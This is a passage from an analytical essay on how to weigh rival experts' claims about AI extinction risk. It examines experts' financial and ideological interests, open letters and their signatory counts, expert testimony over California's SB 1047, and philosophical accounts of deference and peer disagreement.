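The political scientist Ian Bremmer objected that Coxon had reached a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer was questioning Coxon's knowledge rather than his motives, and he ignored Coxon's time at OpenAI. But his objection is a fair reminder that giving up money doesn't make someone an authority on extinction.

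Hubinger's position is more complicated because he still works for Anthropic, and alignment research matters more if AI is dangerous. His estimate of more than 10% fits his choice of career. His admission that his employer has no plan deserves more weight than that estimate, because it embarrasses the company, may alarm its investors, and describes something he sees at work.

### Regulatory capture

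Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves, for example by supporting licences that small competitors can't afford. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to get governments to pass laws that would hurt open-source AI. Hinton replied on X that Ng's theory didn't fit the fact that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

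Hinton's reply is a good defence of his own sincerity. He didn't need Google's permission to support a rule that helped Google, and he gave up his job by leaving. But his sincerity doesn't show that companies aren't exploiting his fear. LeCun made a version of the charge that allows for this possibility. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the regulators, and told Hinton, Bengio and Max Tegmark that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. If LeCun was right, there is reason to be suspicious of the companies' proposals, but not to doubt that Hinton means what he says.

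By 2026 the companies had divided roughly as the theory predicts. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the leading Western developers favoured a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much less keen. A slowdown might preserve the leaders' advantage. But if the danger is real, the people with the strongest models would probably see it first, which would produce the same division.

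The details of a proposal are better evidence than the identity of its supporters. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would hurt newcomers most. Amodei proposed instead that the leading companies give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they can watch how the companies handle safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. The proposal burdens the leading companies, though they could still benefit if governments later made such access a condition of entering the market.

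Huang instead thinks the companies want relief from existing laws. Readers could test this by looking for such exemptions in the bills the companies support. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements and will go on supporting state laws. That doesn't settle the matter, since a company has an interest in describing its own lobbying favorably.

### Effective altruism

In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini that many people working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism. He called it "super toxic" and said that "paranoia" leads its followers inside AI companies to make poor decisions.

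Allegiance differs from a financial motive because loyal members of a movement usually believe what it teaches. But their opinions, like those of Zeteo's nine experts, aren't independent. If 50 members became worried after reading the same few essays, a listener shouldn't count 50 separate judgments. This is a good reason to give less weight to the number of worried effective altruists. It doesn't show that the essays were wrong, and people may also join the movement because they were already afraid of AI.

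LeCun named Amodei as an example, noting that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known funder. Karnofsky's career is weak evidence of Amodei's own beliefs. Forlini gives better evidence, reporting that Amodei and other founders of Anthropic are known to be sympathetic to the movement's ideas and have attended its events. Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

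The charge also applies to far fewer experts than it seems to. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for decades without worrying about extinction, and Bengio says he changed his mind because of ChatGPT. Someone who ignored every effective altruist would still have to account for both men's concerns.

LeCun also said that people in AI companies were having "mental issues", and the *Financial Times* had reported that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling. Distress can distort judgment, but it is also a natural reaction for someone with good reason to think their work may kill people. An observer has to examine the person's reasons to tell which is the case.

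### The interests of people who reassure

LeCun has had his own interests throughout the debate. In 2023 he was the chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its models and stood to lose from rules restricting this. AMI Labs, which Constantin says is building world models for industry, might lose from regulation of AI in general but gain from fear of language models.

Yann LeCun's interests affect some of his statements more than others. In 2023 he said that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" while his employer, Meta, was building them. Because the remark went against Meta's interest, it deserved more weight than his assurances that engineers would keep AI under control. If he repeated it today, it would deserve less weight because it would help his own company.

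Huang's interest is simpler. As Bomey points out, Nvidia can sell more chips if AI keeps growing and governments place few restrictions on it. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" (promoting his own investments), but that he also seemed to be a genuine optimist. It hardly matters to a listener which motive is stronger, because if Huang would say there is no danger whether or not there is any, his saying so is no evidence. However, he also told CBS that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. He had less reason to say this, so it is more informative than his "0%".

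In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the online newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) argues that much of the backlash against the warnings after Coxon's resignation came from people linked to the AI industry. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine increased sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced many of the posts to accounts connected with the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future.

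The findings show that people with an interest in weak regulation actively spread the criticism. They don't show that these people organised it, because thousands of unconnected people would also have started posting at the same time once the story became news. Johnston also looked for accounts promoting the criticism but not for accounts promoting the warnings. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the skeptics were unusually coordinated.

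Model Republic is a party to the dispute. Johnston writes in defence of the safety campaigners and says that their critics have "less-than-pure motivations", so the article is likely to emphasise the critics' connections. Johnston also admits that many well-funded groups are promoting the warnings, and that some of the heaviest posting came from commentators with no known ties to the industry. These admissions are easier to believe because they weaken Johnston's case.

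### Testing "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot"

Scott Alexander replied directly to the charges of marketing and regulatory capture in an October 2026 essay. He argues that experts with no ties to big AI companies are as concerned as those who work for them, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. Trump had already made much the same point about stupidity, but he thought it counted against the executives.

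Showing that academics and company staff are equally concerned requires a figure for each group. Alexander gives only a combined figure from the 2024 ESPAI, in which over half of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Suppose that 30% of respondents worked for companies (an invented figure) and all of them were concerned. About 29% of the academics would also have to be concerned for the total to reach half. The survey result therefore means that many academics are worried, but either group could still be much more concerned than the other.

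If even 29% of academics are concerned, company advertising is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because academics don't profit from it. Alexander can use that to answer the cruder conspiracy theories even if people at AI companies are more concerned than academics. But he also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. To support that, he would have to count how many people in each group have spoken out and how many haven't.

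He offers a list of individuals instead, including Hinton, Bengio, Christiano, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is strong evidence that he is sincere. But the list doesn't show what unaffiliated experts in general think, because everyone on it is worried. It omits Michael I. Jordan, who works at a public institute in Paris, and Melanie Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute. Several people on the list have also founded or joined non-profits that work on AI risk. Donors are more likely to support such groups if they think the danger is serious, so someone who leaves a company may still have an interest in the debate.

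Alexander's evidence about Amodei is much better. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI developers could cooperate. Money from Anthropic can't have caused beliefs he held years before the company existed. It could still affect which remedies he prefers, and whether he thinks his own company should keep building. The 2013 discussion also gives some support to LeCun's charge of allegiance, because it shows that Amodei was talking to leading figures in the AI safety movement before he had a career in AI.

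Alexander mentions LeCun only in a parenthesis, writing that the third godfather "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". This is fair in this context, because Alexander is discussing unaffiliated experts and LeCun isn't one. The same rule excludes Amodei and Altman, so at this stage Alexander treats the two sides alike.

Alexander stops doing so when he turns to the companies' leaders. He defends them by looking at what they said before they had a financial interest, but he doesn't look at LeCun's record, which would partly help LeCun. LeCun dismissed the danger in 2023, before he founded AMI Labs, so his view can't have originated with the $3 billion company. He was working for Meta then, which makes his case weaker than Amodei's, but Alexander's parenthesis leaves all of this out. If an early record is a defence against the charge of a financial motive, Alexander should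 apply it to LeCun too.

### Which way the interests push

Most prominent people in the debate have some interest in what the public believes about AI, and several have interests that push both ways.

| Person | View of the danger | Interest | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Serious | Any Google shares he still holds | Towards reassurance |
| | | His fame as a critic of AI | Towards warning |
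| Yoshua Bengio | Serious | LawZero, his non-profit for safer AI | Towards warning |
| | | Pride in his life's work | Towards reassurance |
| Yann LeCun | Negligible | AMI Labs' freedom to develop AI | Towards reassurance |
| | | AMI Labs' rivalry with language models | Towards criticising those models |
| Andrew Ng | Overstated | The AI investment fund and AI teaching company he founded | Towards reassurance |
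| Dario Amodei | Serious | Anthropic's sales and planned share offering | Both ways |
| Evan Hubinger | Serious | A career in alignment | Towards warning |
| | | A job at Anthropic | Both ways |
| Jacob Coxon | Serious | Unvested Anthropic shares, which he gave up | Towards staying silent |
| | | Public attention | Towards warning |
| Jensen Huang | None by 2030 | Nvidia's chip sales | Towards reassurance |
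| Michael I. Jordan | Not a concern among researchers he knows | A post at a public research institute | No clear push |

The table can't show how strong each interest is. A few more admirers probably matter less to Hinton than chip sales do to Huang. Bengio, unusually, has said that pride in his work once affected his judgment.

A reader who ignored everyone whose money or job gives them a reason to say what they say would have to set aside Huang, Ng, Bengio and Hubinger, as well as LeCun's reassurance. Whether to set Amodei aside would be debatable. Hinton, Coxon and Jordan would remain, and they still disagree.

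## Open letters, signatory lists and expert witnesses in lawmaking

Campaigners who want to avoid arguments about individual experts often collect signatures in bulk. Critics can't dismiss a thousand signatures by pointing to one person's shares or career. A long list may appear to show what a whole profession thinks, but each signature shows only that someone agreed to put their name to a particular text. People sign for different reasons, and organisers rarely publish how many others they asked.

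### Why people sign

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. *Why They're Worried* reports that almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

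Some of the 37 signatories hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, so their signatures did reflect a shared concern. A sample of 37 volunteers can't show how common each motive was among all the signatories, but Vardi's answer shows that readers can't assume everyone who signed shared the fears expressed in the letter.

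The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The remaining signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign, so they could accept or refuse the wording but not change it.

### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories of six open letters and statements on AI agreed to very different things. Five are on their organisers' websites: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The sixth, which Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*, is from companies that favour open-weight models.

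| Statement | What the signatories supported | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 50,000 people in under two months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | More than 300 AI scientists, and other public figures |
| Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, October 2023 | Openness, transparency and broad access to AI | 1,821 people, including scientists, activists and entrepreneurs |
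| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | At least 71,390 people, including 5,000 from another group's petition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keeping humans in charge of AI | Trade unions, religious bodies, campaign groups and individuals |
| Open Weights and American AI Leadership, July 2026 | Keeping open-weight models available | 235 companies |
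| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | 1,171 employees of AI companies by 29 July, and more later |

The pause letter's list was unreliable at first. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top, and the Future of Life Institute told Gorrell, a journalist at Pirate Wires, that both signatures were fake. It said it had removed them and tightened its checks, but Altman's name appeared again. Someone also added Xi Jinping and LeCun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. A few fakes hardly change a total of 50,000, but readers mostly notice the famous names. Because Bengio really had signed, anyone who believed the LeCun entry would have thought that two of the three laureates wanted a pause, although LeCun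 had publicly rejected the letter.

Altman and Gates did sign the Statement on AI Risk two months later. Altman could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority without agreeing to stop training OpenAI's next model, so his signature on one text would have been a poor guide to whether he would sign the other.

The pause letter also cited research by people who had not signed it, which lent it their authority. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were unhappy about being cited. One was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had argued that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. His rule is sound, and it also applies to signatures, which endorse only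 the text signed. Dori-Hacohen later signed the Statement on AI Risk, which is consistent with her objection because that statement doesn't mention human-level machines.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk calls for making the prevention of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sincerely sign it, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly cite the 300 scientists who signed to show that the worry is respectable, but the signatures don't support their own view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

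The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted to show that a growing number of experts take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and a list of signatories serves that purpose well. But the Center described its signatories generously. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* counted Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman as three Turing Award winners. Hellman won for cryptography, and the Center's own list puts him under "Other Notable Figures" instead of "AI Scientists". LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio, was missing from the list, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. Readers who saw only the press release could easily have mistaken Hellman for the third 2018 winner.

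*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists LeCun among the people who agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of AI guidelines, although he is skeptical of existential risk. A campaigner who claimed that everyone who agreed to the principles was worried about extinction would be wrong about at least LeCun.

### The statement on superintelligence

The 2025 statement goes further, because its signatories want a prohibition. Extinction appears only in the introductory note, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. A signatory might care mainly about jobs or civil liberties.

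*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, contains two conflicting descriptions of the proposal. Tegmark says that "experts want to ban it". Russell, who signed, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, since the text forbids development but also sets out how the prohibition could end. But Tegmark's leaves out those conditions, and "experts" without a number sounds like most experts. Tegmark should attribute to the signatories only the sentence they endorsed, according to the rule he gave Reuters in 2023.

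Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as signatories alongside Hinton. The breadth of the list is good evidence that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, which a politician would want to know, but it is not evidence of what computer scientists think. The total number of signatures is even less useful for judging computer scientists' views, because anyone could sign.

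The Pro-Human AI Declaration is even further from expert testimony. The organisations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. A Future of Life Institute summary of the declaration covers human dignity, liberty and the concentration of power but doesn't mention extinction. A union can speak for its members' interests, but its endorsement doesn't show how many of them have an opinion about AI or know much about it.

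### How people cited Pacing the Frontier

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier are much closer to the technology. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and many of the researchers who build the leading models. They agreed that there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the text does not use the word "extinction" or estimate its probability.

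Several news outlets reported a stronger demand than the text contains. The headlines of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) are wrong about the text. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, was more careful and said that it was not a call to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects that a slowdown may soon be necessary. The "may" is faithful to the text, but a signatory list can't establish a consensus because it includes only people who agree.

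Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes two outsiders who interpreted the signatory list differently. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw "such strong consensus" that people ought to pay attention. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories "don't want a pause", only the option to pause. Wildeford's account is better evidence of what the signatories meant, because he had talked to many of them.

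By September the letter was being used as evidence about extinction. After Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) cited the 5% and 10% medians from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, said that concerns seemed to be growing, and presented the July letter as the result of those concerns. Each statement may be true, but a reader would naturally conclude that 1,300 employees had endorsed something like those percentages, which nobody had asked them about.

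In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the letter and explains its mild text, part of which he calls "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Employees could sign if they thought the world should prepare, without accepting a particular view of the dangers. He thinks this was wise because a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. Nate Soares, whose comments he reprints, would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to stop.

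Organisers always face this trade-off, and it limits what anyone can claim afterwards. If vague wording gained 500 extra signatures, those signatures are evidence only for the vague claim. Yet in the same blog post he writes that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees are terrified. Some surely are, but he can't infer that from a letter he praises for letting calmer people sign.

Comments from four OpenAI employees show that people with very different views could accept the wording. Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy with many superintelligences. The comments are better evidence of what these people fear than the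 signatures are, though only about 70 of the original signatories left one.

### The missing denominator

A signatory list shows that at least a certain number of people hold an opinion, but not what proportion of those who could have expressed it do. Surveys give a better estimate of that proportion because the researchers know whom they invited.

Suppose that the 1,171 signatories of Pacing the Frontier came from companies with 5,000 staff in total. The share who signed would be

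1,171 / 5,000 = 23.4%

If the companies had 100,000 staff, it would be

1,171 / 100,000 = 1.2%

In the first case, nearly a quarter of the workforce signed, publicly or anonymously, so the opinion must be common. In the second, almost 99% did not sign, so either a small minority or a majority could hold the opinion. If half of those who agreed signed, support would be 47% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. If only one in 50 signed, support in the second case would be 59%.

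The actual headcount depends on who is counted. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprints, compared the names on the website with staff numbers from LinkedIn on the day of publication.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

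LinkedIn counts are rough, and Trask left out Meta. Meta had 62 signatories at launch, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Google figure is the most doubtful. A headcount of about 10,000 is plausible for DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer who works with its cloud customers. Google's parent company employed about 183,000 people at the end of 2024. If all of them could have signed, Google's share would be about 0.1%.

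Most of those 183,000 people don't work on advanced AI, and many may never have seen the letter, so the larger denominator isn't necessarily better. The most useful figure would be the share of frontier researchers who read the text and signed it. That share was probably well above 4%, since senior scientists signed in large numbers, but nobody has published it. The total was also still rising, from 1,134 at launch to 1,324 in Willison's note five days later. Presumably some of those 190 new signatories already agreed with the letter at launch.

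The 96% of insiders who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree. Some may have agreed but feared for their jobs, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some who signed may have done so because their chief executive had. Someone citing the list can accurately say that at least a thousand insiders, including some of the most senior, want governments to prepare for a slowdown, but not that most insiders do.

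### Lists on the other side

Mozilla's 2023 statement has more signatures than Pacing the Frontier and the same gaps. LeCun, Ng, Arvind Narayanan and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa signed it. The signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety, and said that treating tight private control as the only protection from large-scale harm was "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also acknowledged that openly available models carry risks.

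Signing Mozilla's open letter did not require denying the danger of extinction from AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, signed both the letter and the Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating that danger as a global priority. A skeptic therefore cannot count all 1,821 of Mozilla's signatories as unworried about extinction. Someone can fear advanced AI and also fear leaving it to a few companies.

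The 235 signatories of the open-weights letter of July 2026 are companies, so the letter shows what those businesses want from the government. OpenAI signed it later and within days also endorsed Pacing the Frontier. The two texts don't contradict each other, but campaigners on either side could cite OpenAI as an ally.

Dismissing the other side's list for a defect that one's own list shares is a double standard. Jensen Huang came fairly close to this. Nvidia signed the open-weights letter, which Willison links to Huang's first ever tweet, although the signatories included many companies with an interest in the outcome. Two months later Huang said that people warning of catastrophe must have "ulterior reasons". If an interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit a petition from chip makers and cloud companies. But Huang was not talking about Pacing the Frontier, so he did not quite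 accept one list and reject another.

This evidence doesn't show that LeCun appealed to expert authority selectively. He rejected the pause letter because he disagreed with it and signed Mozilla's because he agreed with it, and neither decision depended on how much he thinks a list of signatories proves.

### Expert witnesses

Signatory lists matter in lawmaking partly because politicians know their own knowledge is limited. A commenter on thezvi's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that credible public signals give policymakers cover to take a wider range of actions. For example, a senator who supports an unfamiliar policy can point to a thousand signatories if it goes wrong.

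Legislators can also hear experts in person. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, introduced himself to the Senate Intelligence Committee as both a New York University professor and Meta's chief AI scientist, so the senators knew his employer as well as his credentials. Unlike someone who only signs a letter, a witness can explain what he means and answer questions. But the committee chooses its witnesses, just as Sanders chose the guests for his briefing.

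### California's SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both cited experts to lawmakers. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety. Wiener's office disclosed that its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Li, Ng and LeCun opposed it.

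When the state Assembly passed the bill, Senator Wiener's office announced that "both of the top two most cited AI researchers of all time", whom it called the "Godfathers of AI", supported the bill. The office used the same words after the bill had failed. It was open about ranking researchers by citations, but the cutoff of two was convenient, because the nickname usually refers to three men and the third opposed the bill.

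Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, relied on a different expert. In a statement quoted by The Voice SF, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic". Limiting the choice to Californians excludes Hinton and Bengio, who work in Canada, but not Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who supported the bill. Living in California seems unlikely to make someone a better judge of AI, though it might help them judge a law's effect on the state's universities and start-ups. Calling the bill "ill informed" is also hard to reconcile with its supporters' expertise, unless Pelosi meant that they were ill informed about innovation and not about AI.

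CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* summarises a commentary in *Fortune* in which Li did write about innovation, arguing that the bill's penalties and open-source restrictions would harm the whole country. Bengio defended the bill in the same magazine. Ng and LeCun thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself. None of these objections depends on the risk of extinction being low, so a lawmaker could have accepted Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and still voted against the bill because they thought it was badly designed.

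Altman had signed the Statement on AI Risk, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Campaigners who expected his signature to commit him to their bill had read too much into it. KQED reported that many of the industry figures who had raised safety concerns were now dismissing the worries behind the bill as science fiction. Anyone who raised those concerns and later dismissed them without explaining the change would be inconsistent, and that would be more serious than opposing a particular bill.

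In their letter against SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats referred to Mozilla's signed statement while discussing the benefits of openness. The statement supports the modest point that many people value open models. But its signatories could not have been giving an opinion on the bill, because they wrote in October 2023, before Wiener had introduced it. They also said that they held different views on how open-source AI should be managed.

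Wiener's best argument was that his bill put into law commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. Anyone could check this, without relying on an expert's reputation, by comparing the bill with the companies' promises. Li's claim about open-source developers could be checked similarly, by reading what the penalties were and who would face them. Both sides might have persuaded more undecided lawmakers by explaining those clauses than by arguing over which eminent researchers were on their side.

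Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. People can assess this argument about the bill's design without knowing who advised him. On the same day he named three experts to help California develop rules for AI: Li, the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

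Newsom's choice of Li looks partisan because she had publicly opposed the bill he had just vetoed, but he also chose Cuéllar, who had taken the danger seriously enough to sign the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. The three experts Newsom chose went on to lead a working group whose report informed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law that he signed a year after the veto.

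## What a consistent standard for deference would require

### Why good intentions are not enough

People can hold experts to a double standard without noticing it. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this on about 1,500 American adults in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They asked each participant to imagine a friend who was trying to make up his mind about a disputed risk and was thinking of reading a book on it. The participant saw the author's photograph and credentials (a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences), then read an extract. The researchers had invented the author and written two versions of the extract, one presenting the risk as well established and the other as doubtful, and they assigned each participant a version at random.

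Participants then said whether they considered the author a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. His credentials were the same in both versions, but his rating depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited the participant's values. People with egalitarian values were over 70 percentage points more likely than people with individualistic values to accept him as an expert when he described climate change as an established risk, and over 50 points less likely when he described the evidence as unsettled. The researchers found similar splits over burying nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

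The participants had nothing to gain from their answers, so most were presumably sincere. The experiment used topics that already divided Americans politically, and it can't show how strong the effect is among people who argue about AI. But it suggests that sincerity does little to stop people from judging expertise selectively. Someone who feels that Hinton is obviously a real expert and LeCun isn't, or the reverse, may only be reacting to the two men's conclusions.

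The participants have one respectable defence of selective deference. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), imagines a weather forecaster who is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow. A sensible listener would rightly conclude from the forecast that the forecaster was crazy. Similarly, someone with good independent reasons to think a claim false may think less of an expert who makes it.

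People who use their own opinion to decide who counts as an expert can't then cite those experts' agreement as further support for it. If a man is sure that AI is harmless and strikes every worried scientist off his list of real experts, those left on the list will agree with him whatever scientists in general think. Their agreement gives him no new reason for his belief. The same is true of a woman who is sure of catastrophe and strikes off the scientists who aren't worried.

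### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

A layperson who can't judge the science still has something to go on. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and other credentials
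- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

The arguments can help even a novice who doesn't fully understand them. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns that quick and fluent replies are a much weaker sign, because a trained debater can produce them without knowing much. A reader of the Munk Debate interviews could list LeCun's reasons for calm and Bengio's reasons for worry, then check which of them the other expert answered.

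Goldman supported his point about experts' interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so critics who give less weight to experts' views because of their employers are guessing how much less weight to give.

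Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't assess an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse when she makes it, but on the day they can see whether she was right. They can't check forecasts of extinction this way, and experts' records on other forecasts are little guide to how well they can predict it. People in the AI debate therefore rely heavily on the number of experts who agree.

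Goldman's most useful point about those numbers comes from imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard from the guru learns nothing more from a follower, or from a thousand followers, even though each follower is right as often as the guru is. This can hold even if the followers don't accept everything the guru says. Suppose that a follower accepts 80% of the guru's opinions, and is just as likely to accept a false one as a true one. The likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, so the agreement should not change the novice's belief.

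A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. This can happen when she has evidence of her own, or when she looks hard for mistakes in the first expert's reasons and finds none. A young researcher who became worried after hearing Hinton adds evidence if she would have noticed and admitted it had his reasons been bad. The same test applies to a former student of LeCun's who repeats that language models are a dead end.

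Outsiders can seldom tell which experts would meet such a standard. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often influence each other or learn from the same person. He seems right about AI, where a few companies and universities train many of the people both sides quote. He concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group, and that a novice often knows too little to let a modest majority decide.

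### Giving peers equal weight

Elga defends the "equal weight view", on which someone who finds that an equally good judge disagrees with her should give that judge's conclusion as much weight as her own. In his example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. Elga says that each should now think it 50% likely that the other is right.

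Suppose that two friends are judging races, and one gives her own judgment a little extra weight, so that she is 70% sure of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she is the better judge, without having learned the result of any race. Elga calls this absurd. People who follow the AI debate can easily make the same mistake. A reader who sides with Hinton in 20 arguments with LeCun, because she finds Hinton more convincing each time, may come to feel that LeCun has a terrible record, when she has only recorded her own opinion 20 times.

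The view makes an exception for answers that seem insane. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one says that each owes $28 while the other says $280, the first can reasonably assume that the second made a mistake. But the exception doesn't apply if each finds the other's answer equally insane and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind. Hinton and LeCun are closer to this second case. LeCun has called the fear of a takeover preposterous, and Hinton has said that it would be silly to put the risk as low as 1%. The fact that each finds the other's view absurd gives a bystander no reason to favor either.

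One objection to equal weight is that it would leave nobody with firm opinions, since intelligent people disagree about nearly everything interesting. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents on contested questions as peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even before considering abortion she expects Beth to be wrong about it. She can admire Beth's intelligence without treating her as an equally good judge of this question.

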